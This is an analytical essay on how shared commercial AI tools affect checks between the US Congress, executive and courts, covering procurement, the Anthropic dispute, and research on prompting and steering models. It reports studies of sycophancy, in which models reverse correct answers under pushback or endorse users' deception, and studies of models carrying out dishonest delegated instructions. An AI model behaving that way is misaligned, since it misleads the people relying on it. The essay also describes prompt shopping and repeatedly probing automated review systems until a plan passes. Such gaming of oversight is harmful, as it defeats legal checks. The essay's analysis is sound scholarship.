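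In 1970 Congress strengthened its general research staff by turning its reference service into the Congressional Research Service and telling it to do more policy analysis for committees. Then President Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated, a practice known as impoundment. Congress responded with the Budget Act of 1974, which took back both power over spending and the means of judging how the president used it. The act put controls on impoundment and created the Congressional Budget Office and a budget committee in each house (Congressional Research Service, *The Congressional Budget Act of 1974*, 1975).

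Democrats controlled Congress and had partisan reasons to oppose Nixon, but the final bill passed the House 401–6 and the Senate 75–0. Alice Rivlin, the CBO's first director, recalled in Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office* that the tension between the branches over budget information "often trumped party affiliation". The act is fairly good evidence of an institutional motive, though some Republicans probably voted for it because they hoped it would restrain spending.

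Rivlin decided early on that the CBO would give estimates and options but never recommend a policy. Its figures displeased Jimmy Carter on energy, Ronald Reagan on his budget and Bill Clinton on health care. Carter's and Clinton's own party controlled Congress at the time, so the CBO provided a check on them that most members of the majority had little reason to provide themselves.

Congress did not protect all its expertise this way. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science and technology, had able staff and support in both parties, but in 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it to save roughly $22 million a year. Reformers still propose reviving it. Rivlin's explanation was that budgeting is an "existential power" of Congress and science policy is not. If she is right, legislators will fund independent judgment when a rival's control of information threatens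 a power they value. They may overlook the need for it when the subject is technical and no president is openly taking anything from them.

### Using the same supplier

Rival officeholders sometimes get their judgment from one source even without AI, as Supreme Court justices do within a single branch. Since 1972, most justices have pooled their clerks to sort through requests for review. One clerk writes a memorandum on each case, and it goes to every justice in the pool. A few justices have stayed out and had their own clerks read the requests, which gives the Court some protection if the shared memorandum misses something.

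Interest groups supply legislators with model bills, draft laws that a member can introduce with few changes. Kao and Ji note that lobbyists sometimes hand drafts to congressional aides, but the practice is best documented in the states. A 2019 investigation by *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found that over eight years, state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of them became law. In a 2014 article, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that lawmakers with less time and staff of their own were more likely to use model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings businesses together with mostly conservative legislators. A legislator may sincerely agree with the group that wrote a bill, but if the bill contains a clause that quietly moves power to a governor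 or an agency, that clause would appear in every state that copied the bill.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest Current Clients* (2023), a model that most states have adopted in some form, lets clients consent in writing to many conflicts of interest. But it bars a lawyer from representing two clients when one is asserting a claim against the other in the same court case, even if both consent.

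The rule protects the clients first. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* describe "loyalty and independent judgment" as essential. A lawyer who represents both sides and spots a weak point in one client's case would have a duty to the other client to use it and a duty to the first to keep quiet. The clients' consent cannot remove the problem, because the court also depends on each side having someone who is trying to win. The D.C. Bar cites "institutional interests" in public confidence as the basis for its absolute ban. Conflicts can also extend to a lawyer's colleagues, so a firm cannot normally solve the problem by assigning a different partner to each side.

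The rule does not cover software, and opposing lawyers have long searched the same databases of court decisions while deciding for themselves what to argue. An AI tool that drafts the argument does part of the lawyer's job, possibly for both sides. If it keeps each customer's information separate, it need not help one side against the other, but it could still miss the same weak point for both.

### What an AI tool keeps and loses

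A commercial AI tool follows instructions as a new aide would, but it has no career tied to the office. The company that sells it can also profit from serving every branch at once.

| Channel | With human staff | What a commercial AI tool keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing loyal staff | The officeholder picks people who share the aim, or a critic who will test it | The office can choose among products and tell the tool whose interests to serve | The company has already trained the model, and a rival branch can choose the same one |
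| Tying the aide's career to the officeholder | Good work can bring promotion or a reference, and an aide can resign in protest | The company wants the office to renew its contract | The tool gains nothing if the office wins and has no reputation of its own to protect |
| Reviewing the work | The officeholder questions the aide and rejects weak drafts | The office can demand sources, objections and new drafts at little cost | No aide answers personally for a mistake, and drafts may arrive faster than anyone can check them |

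## Which AI tools do the branches share, and can one branch cut off another?

By late 2026 the House, the Senate and executive agencies could all use OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for official work. Some federal judges also used ChatGPT. But people do not always use the tools they are allowed to use, and those who do may use them only to correct grammar. The published figures are most complete on who has permission to use the tools and least complete on how much judgment people delegate to them.

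### Congress

The Senate allowed staff to try early chatbots in 2023, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. In March 2026 the office of the sergeant at arms, which runs the chamber's computer systems, approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for use with official Senate data. Each employee could have Copilot and a licence for either ChatGPT or Gemini at no cost. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reproduces the announcement, which recommends Copilot for drafting, briefing material, research and analysis.

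Copilot in the Senate can use Senate data only if a user puts it into the prompt. An aide who pastes in one section of a bill will therefore get no warning about a clause in another section, and must still spot many such problems unaided. More advanced tools, known as agents, can search files and carry out a series of tasks on their own. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that the Senate had still not authorised them in September 2026. Senator Bernie Moreno said his office used an AI "staffer" called Albert for research, but the office did not tell NPR what powered it or whether it complied with Senate rules.

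The House has approved the same three chatbots and Anthropic's Claude. Roll Call (2026) described these approvals as conditional, citing a review of internal policies by the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit led by former congressional staffers. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025. A House hearing record shows that 150 members' offices had licences before the scheme opened to every office in January 2026. By August roughly half the licences were in use, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

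Spending records also partly show which AI tools the House uses. Quartz (2026) relays a CNBC analysis that found $113,740 in identifiable House payments to AI companies in the year to March 2026, with $100,580 for ChatGPT and $13,160 for Claude. The Next Web's *Congress hasn’t written AI’s rules yet* reports that at least 71 members' offices, about one in six, paid for ChatGPT. These figures are a minimum for House use of AI because they leave out free accounts and AI features in other software.

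Some House staff delegate judgment to AI. One Republican aide told The Washington Post that he used Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. The subcommittee he worked for had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write questions for them. A model that suggests witnesses and questions can influence what a committee learns about the executive. Neither chamber has published a count of how often this happens.

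House guidance bars staff from using AI to finalise legislation or make personnel decisions, and from entering constituents' personal information into AI tools. Wilson (2026) testified to the House that staff at every training session she had led on Capitol Hill were unsure what they were allowed to do with AI. Nobody The Washington Post asked knew of either chamber disciplining anyone for breaking its AI rules.

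In June 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted a summary of a defence amendment with Claude's name and a time-stamp still in the text. Luna said she had not used AI to write the amendment itself, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. The lawyers in that House office, the Office of Legislative Counsel, turn members' ideas into legal text and can catch a model's mistake before a bill is introduced. They may have less time for each bill if members send them many more drafts.

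House officials had an institutional reason to adopt AI. One person familiar with the chamber's operations told The Washington Post that the House could oversee the executive effectively only if it kept pace with how the executive worked. But the House's version of Copilot will not criticise parties, politicians or political groups. It could probably still explain to an aide how a bill weakens Congress, but it might refuse to write an argument blaming the president.

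### Executive agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) has negotiated very low prices on AI tools for executive agencies. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that agencies had placed more than 120 orders through the GSA's programme by May 2026, and that a GSA official said this had made the technology available to about 3.4 million people across government. That figure counts people with access, and OpenAI's claim of more than a million users includes state and local governments, so neither number shows how many federal employees use these tools or what they ask for.

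ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department intended to draft regulations with Gemini. Officials told staff that the model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a first draft. He told staff that the rules did not need to be perfect, only "good enough". The department had already used Gemini on an unpublished aviation rule.

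An agency can regulate only as far as Congress has authorised, so whoever drafts a rule has to judge what the statute allows. Gemini might draft a rule that exceeds that authority, and an official trying to meet a 30-day target would have little reason to check for this. Zerzan's figures are targets, though, and do not show how many rules the department has drafted this way or how heavily its lawyers rewrote them. Courts can review the finished rules, but normally only after someone sues.

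### Federal judges

In December 2025, Northwestern University researchers surveyed a random sample of 502 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. LawNext reports that 61.6 per cent of them used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, if only rarely. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily. The most common choices were the AI research features in Westlaw, a legal database, which 38.4 per cent had used, and ChatGPT, at 28.6 per cent.

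Few judges reported delegating much judgment to AI. Thirty per cent used it for legal research, but only 1.8 per cent, about two judges, used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents for filing. The same proportion said they used it to "make decisions", and 4.5 per cent said they used it to "inform decisions". Research and decision-making overlap, because a judge who asks a model which precedents matter has delegated some of the reasoning. Judges' staff may delegate more. Almost 40 per cent of judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and some did not know how their clerks used it.

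The researchers gave a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which covers only chance in drawing the sample. Of the judges they selected, 390, or nearly four in five, did not reply. About 69 of the 112 who did reply used AI. The share for the whole sample could therefore be anywhere from about 14 per cent, if none of the 390 used AI, to 91 per cent, if all of them did. The true share is probably not close to either extreme, but the survey is not enough to establish it precisely.

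The replies are not fully consistent either. Although 38.4 per cent of judges said they had never used any of the listed tools at work, 50.9 per cent said in answer to another question that they did not use AI in their work. Some occasional users may not have thought their use worth counting, or judges may have been reluctant to admit to it. More seriously for disputes between branches, only six appeals judges replied and the survey excluded the Supreme Court. It therefore provides very little information about the judges who usually make the final ruling in such disputes.

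### The same models under different names

A judge who avoids ChatGPT may still be using an OpenAI model. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis have said that their AI products use models from outside developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies sell to Congress, executive agencies and courts. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. A House aide using Copilot, an agency lawyer using ChatGPT and a judge using a legal research product could all be relying on models from one company without knowing it.

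Two branches that use the same AI model would not necessarily get the same answer. A legal research product searches a database of cases and gives the model its own instructions before the user's question. Companies also update their models often, and two people rarely word a question the same way. Products built on the same model may share its errors and still differ in what they find, so we can't tell from a list of approved tools how similar the branches' advice has become.

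Nobody has measured how often officeholders on opposite sides of a dispute between branches relied on the same model, or published figures on AI use by White House lawyers or the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Payment records and licence counts cannot substitute for this data, because they do not show whether an aide asked for a summary of a bill or for a view on whether it was constitutional.

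### What the executive can require of suppliers

Madison's rules on appointments and salaries would not protect a branch if a rival controlled its access to analysis. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this problem in 2023, when he asked who in government would control access to AI. The executive has an advantage because it buys far more AI than either of the other branches.

The executive branch has used its buying power to influence what models produce. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second barred developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless users asked for them or could readily see them. Agencies had to include the principles in their contracts, and a supplier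 that broke them could be made to pay for removing its model. The Office of Management and Budget issued detailed instructions that December.

The order does not bind Congress or the courts. But a company may not want to maintain a separate model for each branch, so changes it makes to satisfy the executive could reach the other two. If executive officials considered a certain criticism of presidential power ideological, and a supplier trained its model to avoid that criticism, a senator's aide using the model would be less likely to see it. The exception for judgments that users ask for reduces this danger, but only for aides who already know what to ask.

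### The Claude dispute

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, an executive agency, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1 per agency for up to a year. Congress and the courts had to approve the arrangement for themselves and buy through their own contracts, so the executive negotiated their price but did not control their purchases. It isn't clear how many agencies accepted the offer, or whether any court did.

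The deal ran into trouble because of a separate contract with the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase it out. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

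GSA ended the $1 deal that day, so Congress and the courts lost the price it had negotiated for them. GSA also removed Anthropic from its main purchasing schedule and from USAi.gov, where agencies test AI models. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that staff at the Department of Health and Human Services had been able to put questions to Claude and that the Office of Personnel Management was testing it. According to FedScoop, the health department shut off all access before it had received detailed instructions. Within the executive branch, then, one presidential social media post was enough to take a tool away from an entire department.

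Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's directive and one of Hegseth's two designations. She did not require the Defense Department to use Claude (AP, 2026), and she delayed the order for a week so the government could appeal. On 3 April GSA announced it was restoring Anthropic to its position before the ban. Three days later the government told the court that it had withdrawn its earlier instructions and restored access across agencies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (2026).

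The two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, and she made her block permanent, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's other designation 2–1. The law behind that designation covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if its motives were good, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

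The Defense Department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. But the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

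Meanwhile, GSA is selling Claude again. In November 2026 its *Buy SI* listed Claude at a 40 per cent discount on usage charges until January 2029. It also listed a 50 per cent discount on ChatGPT until December 2028 and low prices for Gemini and for Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The list is open to "all federal" buyers but does not mention Congress or the courts.

### Who lost access?

The House did not withdraw permission to use Claude, though some offices may have stopped using it as a precaution. On 10 March, while the ban was in force, Newsmax's *Senate Green Lights ChatGPT, Copilot for Staff* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that House staff could use Claude under certain restrictions. Roll Call found it still on the approved list in late April, as did The Washington Post in August. In September, a House staffer told NPR that Anthropic's tools were approved for various uses.

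House offices also seem to have bought much of their access outside GSA's deal. CNBC found 37 payments for Claude in the year to March 2026. The average payment, about $356, looks more like an ordinary subscription than a $1 government offer. POPVOX found that House spending on AI software rose sharply in the first three months of 2026, but its quarterly figures can't show whether any office cancelled Claude in the weeks after the ban.

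The Senate had not approved Claude before Trump's directive, so it lost no approved access. Claude was not among the chatbots the Senate allowed in 2023, and it was still absent when the Senate's approval of the other three became public eleven days after the directive. The sergeant at arms gave no public reason for this. The dispute may have kept Claude off the later list, but given the earlier absence, it need not be the reason.

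There is no public report of a court losing access. In the Northwestern survey, completed two months before the ban, only one of the 112 judges had used Claude, and only rarely. More judges could have been affected through legal research products, because Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. A legal publisher that sold to both the military and the courts might have had to drop Anthropic's models from a product that judges used. Lin permanently blocked that broader demand in August, and there is no public sign that any publisher had complied.

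In June the executive came closer to cutting off the other branches, though unintentionally. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer and did not restore them until the department lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days, and anyone in Congress or the courts who had started using it lost access. The order did not cover older versions of Claude.

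According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the order followed a warning from Amazon that users might be able to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and House members wrote to demand an explanation. Their letter is a modest example of Congress questioning the executive over access to AI. No public account shows that the order disrupted a House office's work. But the order does show that separate contracts protect a branch only from losing the executive's purchasing terms, not from the executive using its regulatory powers to make the supplier withdraw the product.

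Dependence on a tool would make such a loss more serious. FedScoop reports that Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement scholar at George Washington University, has argued that low introductory prices can hide how hard it will be to leave a product once people have built their work around it. Congress and the courts could switch to another supplier, as executive agencies had to do in February, but even a few weeks of disruption could matter during a dispute, particularly if the executive knew it was coming. The Committee on House Administration has announced a request for money to develop the House's own AI agent, which might still run on a commercial model.

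The executive could also influence the other branches' tools because it is a much larger customer. In the year to March 2026, House offices made $13,160 in identifiable payments for Claude, while Anthropic's Defense Department contract was worth up to $200 million. A supplier that had to displease one of these customers would normally choose the House. Anthropic refused the department's terms and sued, but by May 2026 its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, so it could afford to lose the contract. A smaller company might have changed its model to keep the executive's business, and then sold the changed model to Congress.

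## Can an officeholder's ambition steer what an AI system produces?

A human aide who knows that the president worries about the war powers may look for threats to them without being asked. A model has only its training, the instructions people give it and the documents it can reach, so an officeholder's ambition can affect its output only through those. Steerability is how far a user's instructions and aims change what an AI system produces. Models seem easy to steer when the user wants an argument, but are less predictable when the user wants a verdict.

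### How people steer a model

Suppose a White House lawyer is reviewing a bill like the War Powers Resolution. The lawyer could ask a model whether the sixty-day limit is constitutional, or ask how the limit weakens the president. The second question assumes that the limit does weaken the president, and the model will probably explain how. The lawyer could also tell the model to act, for example, as counsel to the president, and upload Nixon's veto message but leave out the committee report that defends the bill. If the lawyer doesn't like the answer, they can reword the question and try again.

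Anyone with a login can do these things. Two other methods are usually available only to the institution. It can write system instructions, which are text that the product adds to every user's question, normally without showing it to them. It can also pay for custom training, which changes the model itself by training it further on chosen material, such as an office's past opinions. The tool that a senator's aide steers may therefore already reflect someone else's instructions or training.

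### Moving judgment to an earlier stage

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), the law professors Andrew Coan and Harry Surden argue that AI can't relieve judges of moral and political judgment. Under the "law of conservation of judgment" they propose, judgment that disappears from one stage of a decision turns up at another. A judge who asks a model to decide a case still has to choose the model, the wording and the method of interpretation. If the judge doesn't choose a method, the model's answer will still depend on one.

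*AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), a shorter version of the argument, uses the example of the Third Amendment, which bars the peacetime quartering of soldiers in a house without the owner's consent. Asked whether the amendment would stop a state governor from moving into someone's home, ChatGPT said no because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude said yes because the amendment protects homes from the government. The question had not mentioned either approach, but ChatGPT followed the amendment's literal text and Claude followed its purpose.

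Coan and Surden then asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to write opinions as a Supreme Court justice on abortion and on race in university admissions, varying the instructions about how to interpret the Constitution. Living constitutionalism allows the Constitution's meaning to develop over time, while originalism ties it to what the public understood when the text was adopted. The longer description of originalism added that the original meaning is often unclear, and that judges may then consider precedent and moral reasoning. The two models reached the same result every time.

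| Method in the instructions | Abortion | Race in admissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept the precedent | Kept the precedent |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | Kept the precedent | Kept the precedent |
| Originalism, short description | Overruled it | Overruled it |
| Originalism, long description | Kept the precedent | Overruled it, according to the results table, though the article's text says the models kept it |

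Adding one paragraph about originalism was enough to reverse the abortion ruling. A president with no interest in legal theory could benefit from a lawyer who knows which paragraph to add.

In the admissions case, both models used originalism to reject affirmative action, although Coan and Surden report a fairly strong scholarly consensus that it is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. Coan and Surden suggest that the models had associated originalism with political conservatism. If so, a user who asks only for a legal method may get a party's positions as well. For example, a conservative senator who wanted an originalist defence of Congress's war powers might receive arguments that conservative lawyers have often made for the president.

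Coan and Surden call the simulation illustrative, and it was too small to support general claims about models. Their argument about judgment is persuasive without it, but it does not show that the judgment stays with the officeholder. A lawyer's aims can govern the answer when the lawyer specifies the method, but otherwise the choice of method depends on how a company trained its model. Nobody in the lawyer's branch may know that there was a choice to make.

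### Asking until the answer suits

Judges have begun asking AI models what legal words mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, consulted ChatGPT in a dispute over whether "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that the model gave an unqualified yes to some prompts and the opposite answer to others. That question did not decide the case, but a party that knew which prompts produced which answer could have shown the court only one of them.

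Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 invented insurance disputes, wording each question nine ways. One version asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no", another reversed the order to "no or yes", and others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. Models gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. The researchers warn that this invites "prompt shopping", in which a user rewords a question until the desired answer appears.

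The test was severe because one different answer among the nine wordings counted as a failure, and some wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too. Most of the models were also small. The headline figure makes GPT-4 look much less consistent than it was. It gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes, and to at least eight in 68 of them. Even so, a user willing to try all nine could nearly always have found one that produced the other answer.

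The same study gives a reason for caution about custom training. When asked the basic question, one version of Meta's Llama model answered that the customer was covered in 80 of the 138 disputes before it was trained to follow instructions, and in none afterward. Training a model on a department's legal opinions is different, but it could also change answers that nobody meant to change.

Sometimes a user can get a different answer without rewording the question. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme summarised 500 federal appeals cases in which the judges had disagreed. They asked three models which party should win each case, repeating each question 20 times in identical words, with settings meant to minimise random variation. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 to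 50.4 per cent.

If each run has a probability p of producing the answer a user wants, and the runs are independent, the chance of getting it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model sides with the president in 6 runs out of 20, or 30 per cent of the time. Five runs would then give the president's lawyer an 83 per cent chance of at least one favourable answer. The lawyer could file that answer and delete the rest. A legal expert who compared some of the conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. A president reading the favourable answer could not tell from its quality that most runs had gone the other way.

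Repeating a question would not always produce a different answer. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times to nearly nine questions in ten. These models date from 2024, and later ones may be more stable. OpenAI's o1, an early model built to reason at length before answering, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was given, which suggests that it was more stable than GPT-4o.

### When prompting does not work

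Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found a limit to how far an AI system can be steered. They repeated an experiment that other scholars had run on 31 US federal judges, using a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how well the lower court's decision fit precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern, as law students had in the same experiment.

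Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none of their prompts worked. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that they had Claude write and then lightly edited, they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

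Posner described a similar pattern in an April 2026 lecture. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute, AI models followed the rules consistently, while human judges varied and sometimes made mistakes. Posner attributes the difference to models learning from the "official story" in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges.

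This explanation could reconcile his results with Coan and Surden's. Published opinions contain many originalist arguments, so a model can produce one on request. They contain few open admissions that a judge ruled for someone out of sympathy, and few statements that a law is bad because it would make the president less important. An officeholder may therefore have to put ambition into legal terms before a model will act on it, much as Nixon gave only public reasons for his veto. Neither study tested this, and although Posner and Saran found no prompt that worked, one may still exist.

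Models can also be more consistent than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced defendants in two fictional cases, and the models' sentences varied less. But the judges' sentences varied partly because they came from different people, and the comparison does not show how easily a prosecutor could change a model's sentence by continuing to argue with it.

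### Models that agree too easily

After each opinion, Coan and Surden listed standard arguments for the other side and told the model to consider them and rewrite its decision. Both models reversed their decisions in all eight cases. Coan and Surden treat this as sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear.

That may be part of the explanation, but a model that receives a one-sided list and an instruction to rewrite could also reasonably treat the message as a request for the opposite opinion. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is not a fault either, and constitutional law often has no agreed answer to check the change against.

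Fanous and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, avoided that difficulty by using mathematical and medical questions with known answers. When they disputed the answers of three leading models, the models changed their answers in about 58 per cent of cases. In about 44 per cent of all cases the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in about 15 per cent it moved from right to wrong. A user who pushes back will therefore often get a better answer, but a user who is wrong and insistent can sometimes get the model to agree.

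AI models show the same tendency when they give personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

None of these tests involved officeholders. If the tendency carries over, a sycophantic model would support whatever the user seems to want at that moment. It would help a president eager to defend the office, and it would also give good reasons to stay out to a senator who hinted that he would rather not fight a president of his own party. Madison wanted officeholders' interests tied to the rights of their office, but the model would follow the person's wishes whether or not they serve the office. It may also change those wishes, if the senator comes away more certain than before.

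### Setting a goal and letting the machine cheat

An officeholder who delegates to an AI system can get a dishonest result without asking for one. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so lying earned more money. About 95 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with only 12 to 16 per cent of those who delegated the reporting to a machine by choosing a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. Participants who had to give the machine explicit rules cheated much less than those who chose a goal, apparently because a vague goal let people profit from a lie without spelling it out.

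In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a large language model. They did not always request more cheating from the models than from people, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding a specific prohibition reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

A president could likewise ask for "the strongest legal basis" for keeping troops abroad past a deadline, without telling anyone to misstate the law. The request is honest if everyone understands that the result is advocacy, but the president might then mislead people by presenting it as a neutral opinion on what the law allows. A model might refuse some requests, depending on its training, but it would be less likely to refuse this one than a lawyer like Jack Goldsmith, who withdrew the torture memorandum.

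The experiments involved small payments and people with no public reputation to lose. Officials who sign a legal opinion risk exposure in court or in the press, which should restrain some of them.

### Can a president steer the whole executive branch?

So far the person steering the model has been its user, who in the executive branch is usually a subordinate. That subordinate may want to please the president, protect a department or just meet a deadline. In a 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that AI could let the president's preferences override all of these motives.

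The unitary executive theory holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. Rozenshtein points out that no president could do this in practice. The executive branch has nearly three million employees, and even a diligent president can form a view on only perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. Officials decide the rest, and they can delay or misread instructions they dislike.

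He imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would use it to check how well every memo and recommendation matched the president's priorities. The model could also supply a presidential "opinion" on matters the president had never considered, such as wetlands permits or the labelling of organic food. Staff would occasionally check a few of its decisions with the president and correct the model where it was wrong.

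Rozenshtein thinks today's technology could do this, but his model is a projection. His nearest real example is from early 2025, when the administration emailed federal employees about accepting new conditions or leaving. He says the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body Trump had set up, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort the replies, and later used AI to judge whether employees' work was essential. Sorting emails is a much simpler task than predicting a president's view of a permit.

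The president also probably would not be in control. Presidents say little about organic labels in their speeches, so the model would have to extrapolate. The president would keep the formal authority, but the staff who chose the model's training material and decided which answers to check would have much of the real authority. If the staff made a mistake, agencies might faithfully carry it out, believing it was what the president wanted.

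If the system did work, it would strengthen presidential ambition at each of the five steps. It could search every bill for clauses that weakened the presidency, which would take more close reading than any White House staff could do. Rozenshtein worries most that it would also remove the friction inside the executive branch, including expert dissent and professional independence, which he thinks may help prevent tyranny.

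### Learning what an inherited system will approve

A president might also gain control of AI systems that earlier governments built to keep officials within the law. Peterson (2026) models this possibility mathematically in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. He starts from the idea that governments can use unpredictable AI tools in administration only if they add stable rules for approving or flagging the tools' output. Those rules make violations easier to detect, but they also allow a later government to submit successive versions of a plan and learn which ones pass.

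Peterson describes an executive that wants to turn a regulatory agency against its political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, the executive would have to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or leak. With an automated review system, the executive could revise each case until the system approved it.

A simplified version of his model uses the same arithmetic as repeated prompting. Let q be the chance that one attempt passes review, weakens a legal restraint and survives long enough to matter. With M attempts at each of N decision points, the chance of at least one success is

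1 − (1 − q)ᴹᴺ

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 1 per cent. Fifty attempts at one decision point would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. Fifty attempts at each of ten decision points would have a more than 99 per cent chance. Limits on the number of attempts reduce M, and quicker legal challenges reduce q.

In the model, standardising the rules deters open lawbreaking, because departures from the rules become obvious. But it also raises q, because what an official learns from one attempt applies more reliably to the next. Peterson assumes that the deterrent effect shrinks as standardisation increases. On that assumption, reforms that protect the public at first can add to the danger if standardisation goes past a certain point.

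The model shows how this could happen, but Peterson does not estimate how likely it is. My simplified formula above treats attempts as independent, but a string of rejected plans might alert an inspector or a journalist.

### Who writes the prompt for Congress?

Congress has no single person whose preferences could train a model, as a president's could. Each of its 535 members can steer an AI tool towards their own aims, which mostly concern policy, party or re-election. A member of the minority can use AI to defend Congress with a forceful argument that the president has usurped its powers, but a member of the president's party can use it, possibly the same product, to write an equally fluent reply. A member's ambition can therefore steer what AI produces without leading the member to defend Congress.

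A whole chamber could in principle use system instructions to protect its interests. The House could tell its AI tools to flag any clause that moves power to the executive, whichever party proposed it. But a majority loyal to the president may not want that instruction. House officials have so far been more concerned with avoiding offence, and the House's Copilot will not criticise politicians, whichever member asks. The White House, by contrast, could add an instruction to protect presidential power without asking anyone else.

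In the office of a member of Congress, an aide often types the prompts. If Kao and Ji's findings about bills also hold for prompts, the aide would probably know what the member wants on abortion but might have to guess the member's views on the powers of Congress. Each Supreme Court justice has separate chambers, so nine groups of people could question a model in nine different ways.

### Steerability by task

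Officeholders can steer an AI system most reliably when they ask it to draft an argument for a chosen side. Anthropic tested a similar task in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), giving models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions and checking whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 per cent, GPT-5 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 66 per cent. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the grader, so small differences between companies mean little. The requests also concerned party politics more than disputes between branches of government. Still, the scores suggest that lawyers for Congress and the president could get help of similar quality from most leading models, unless a developer or an institution had restricted the subject.

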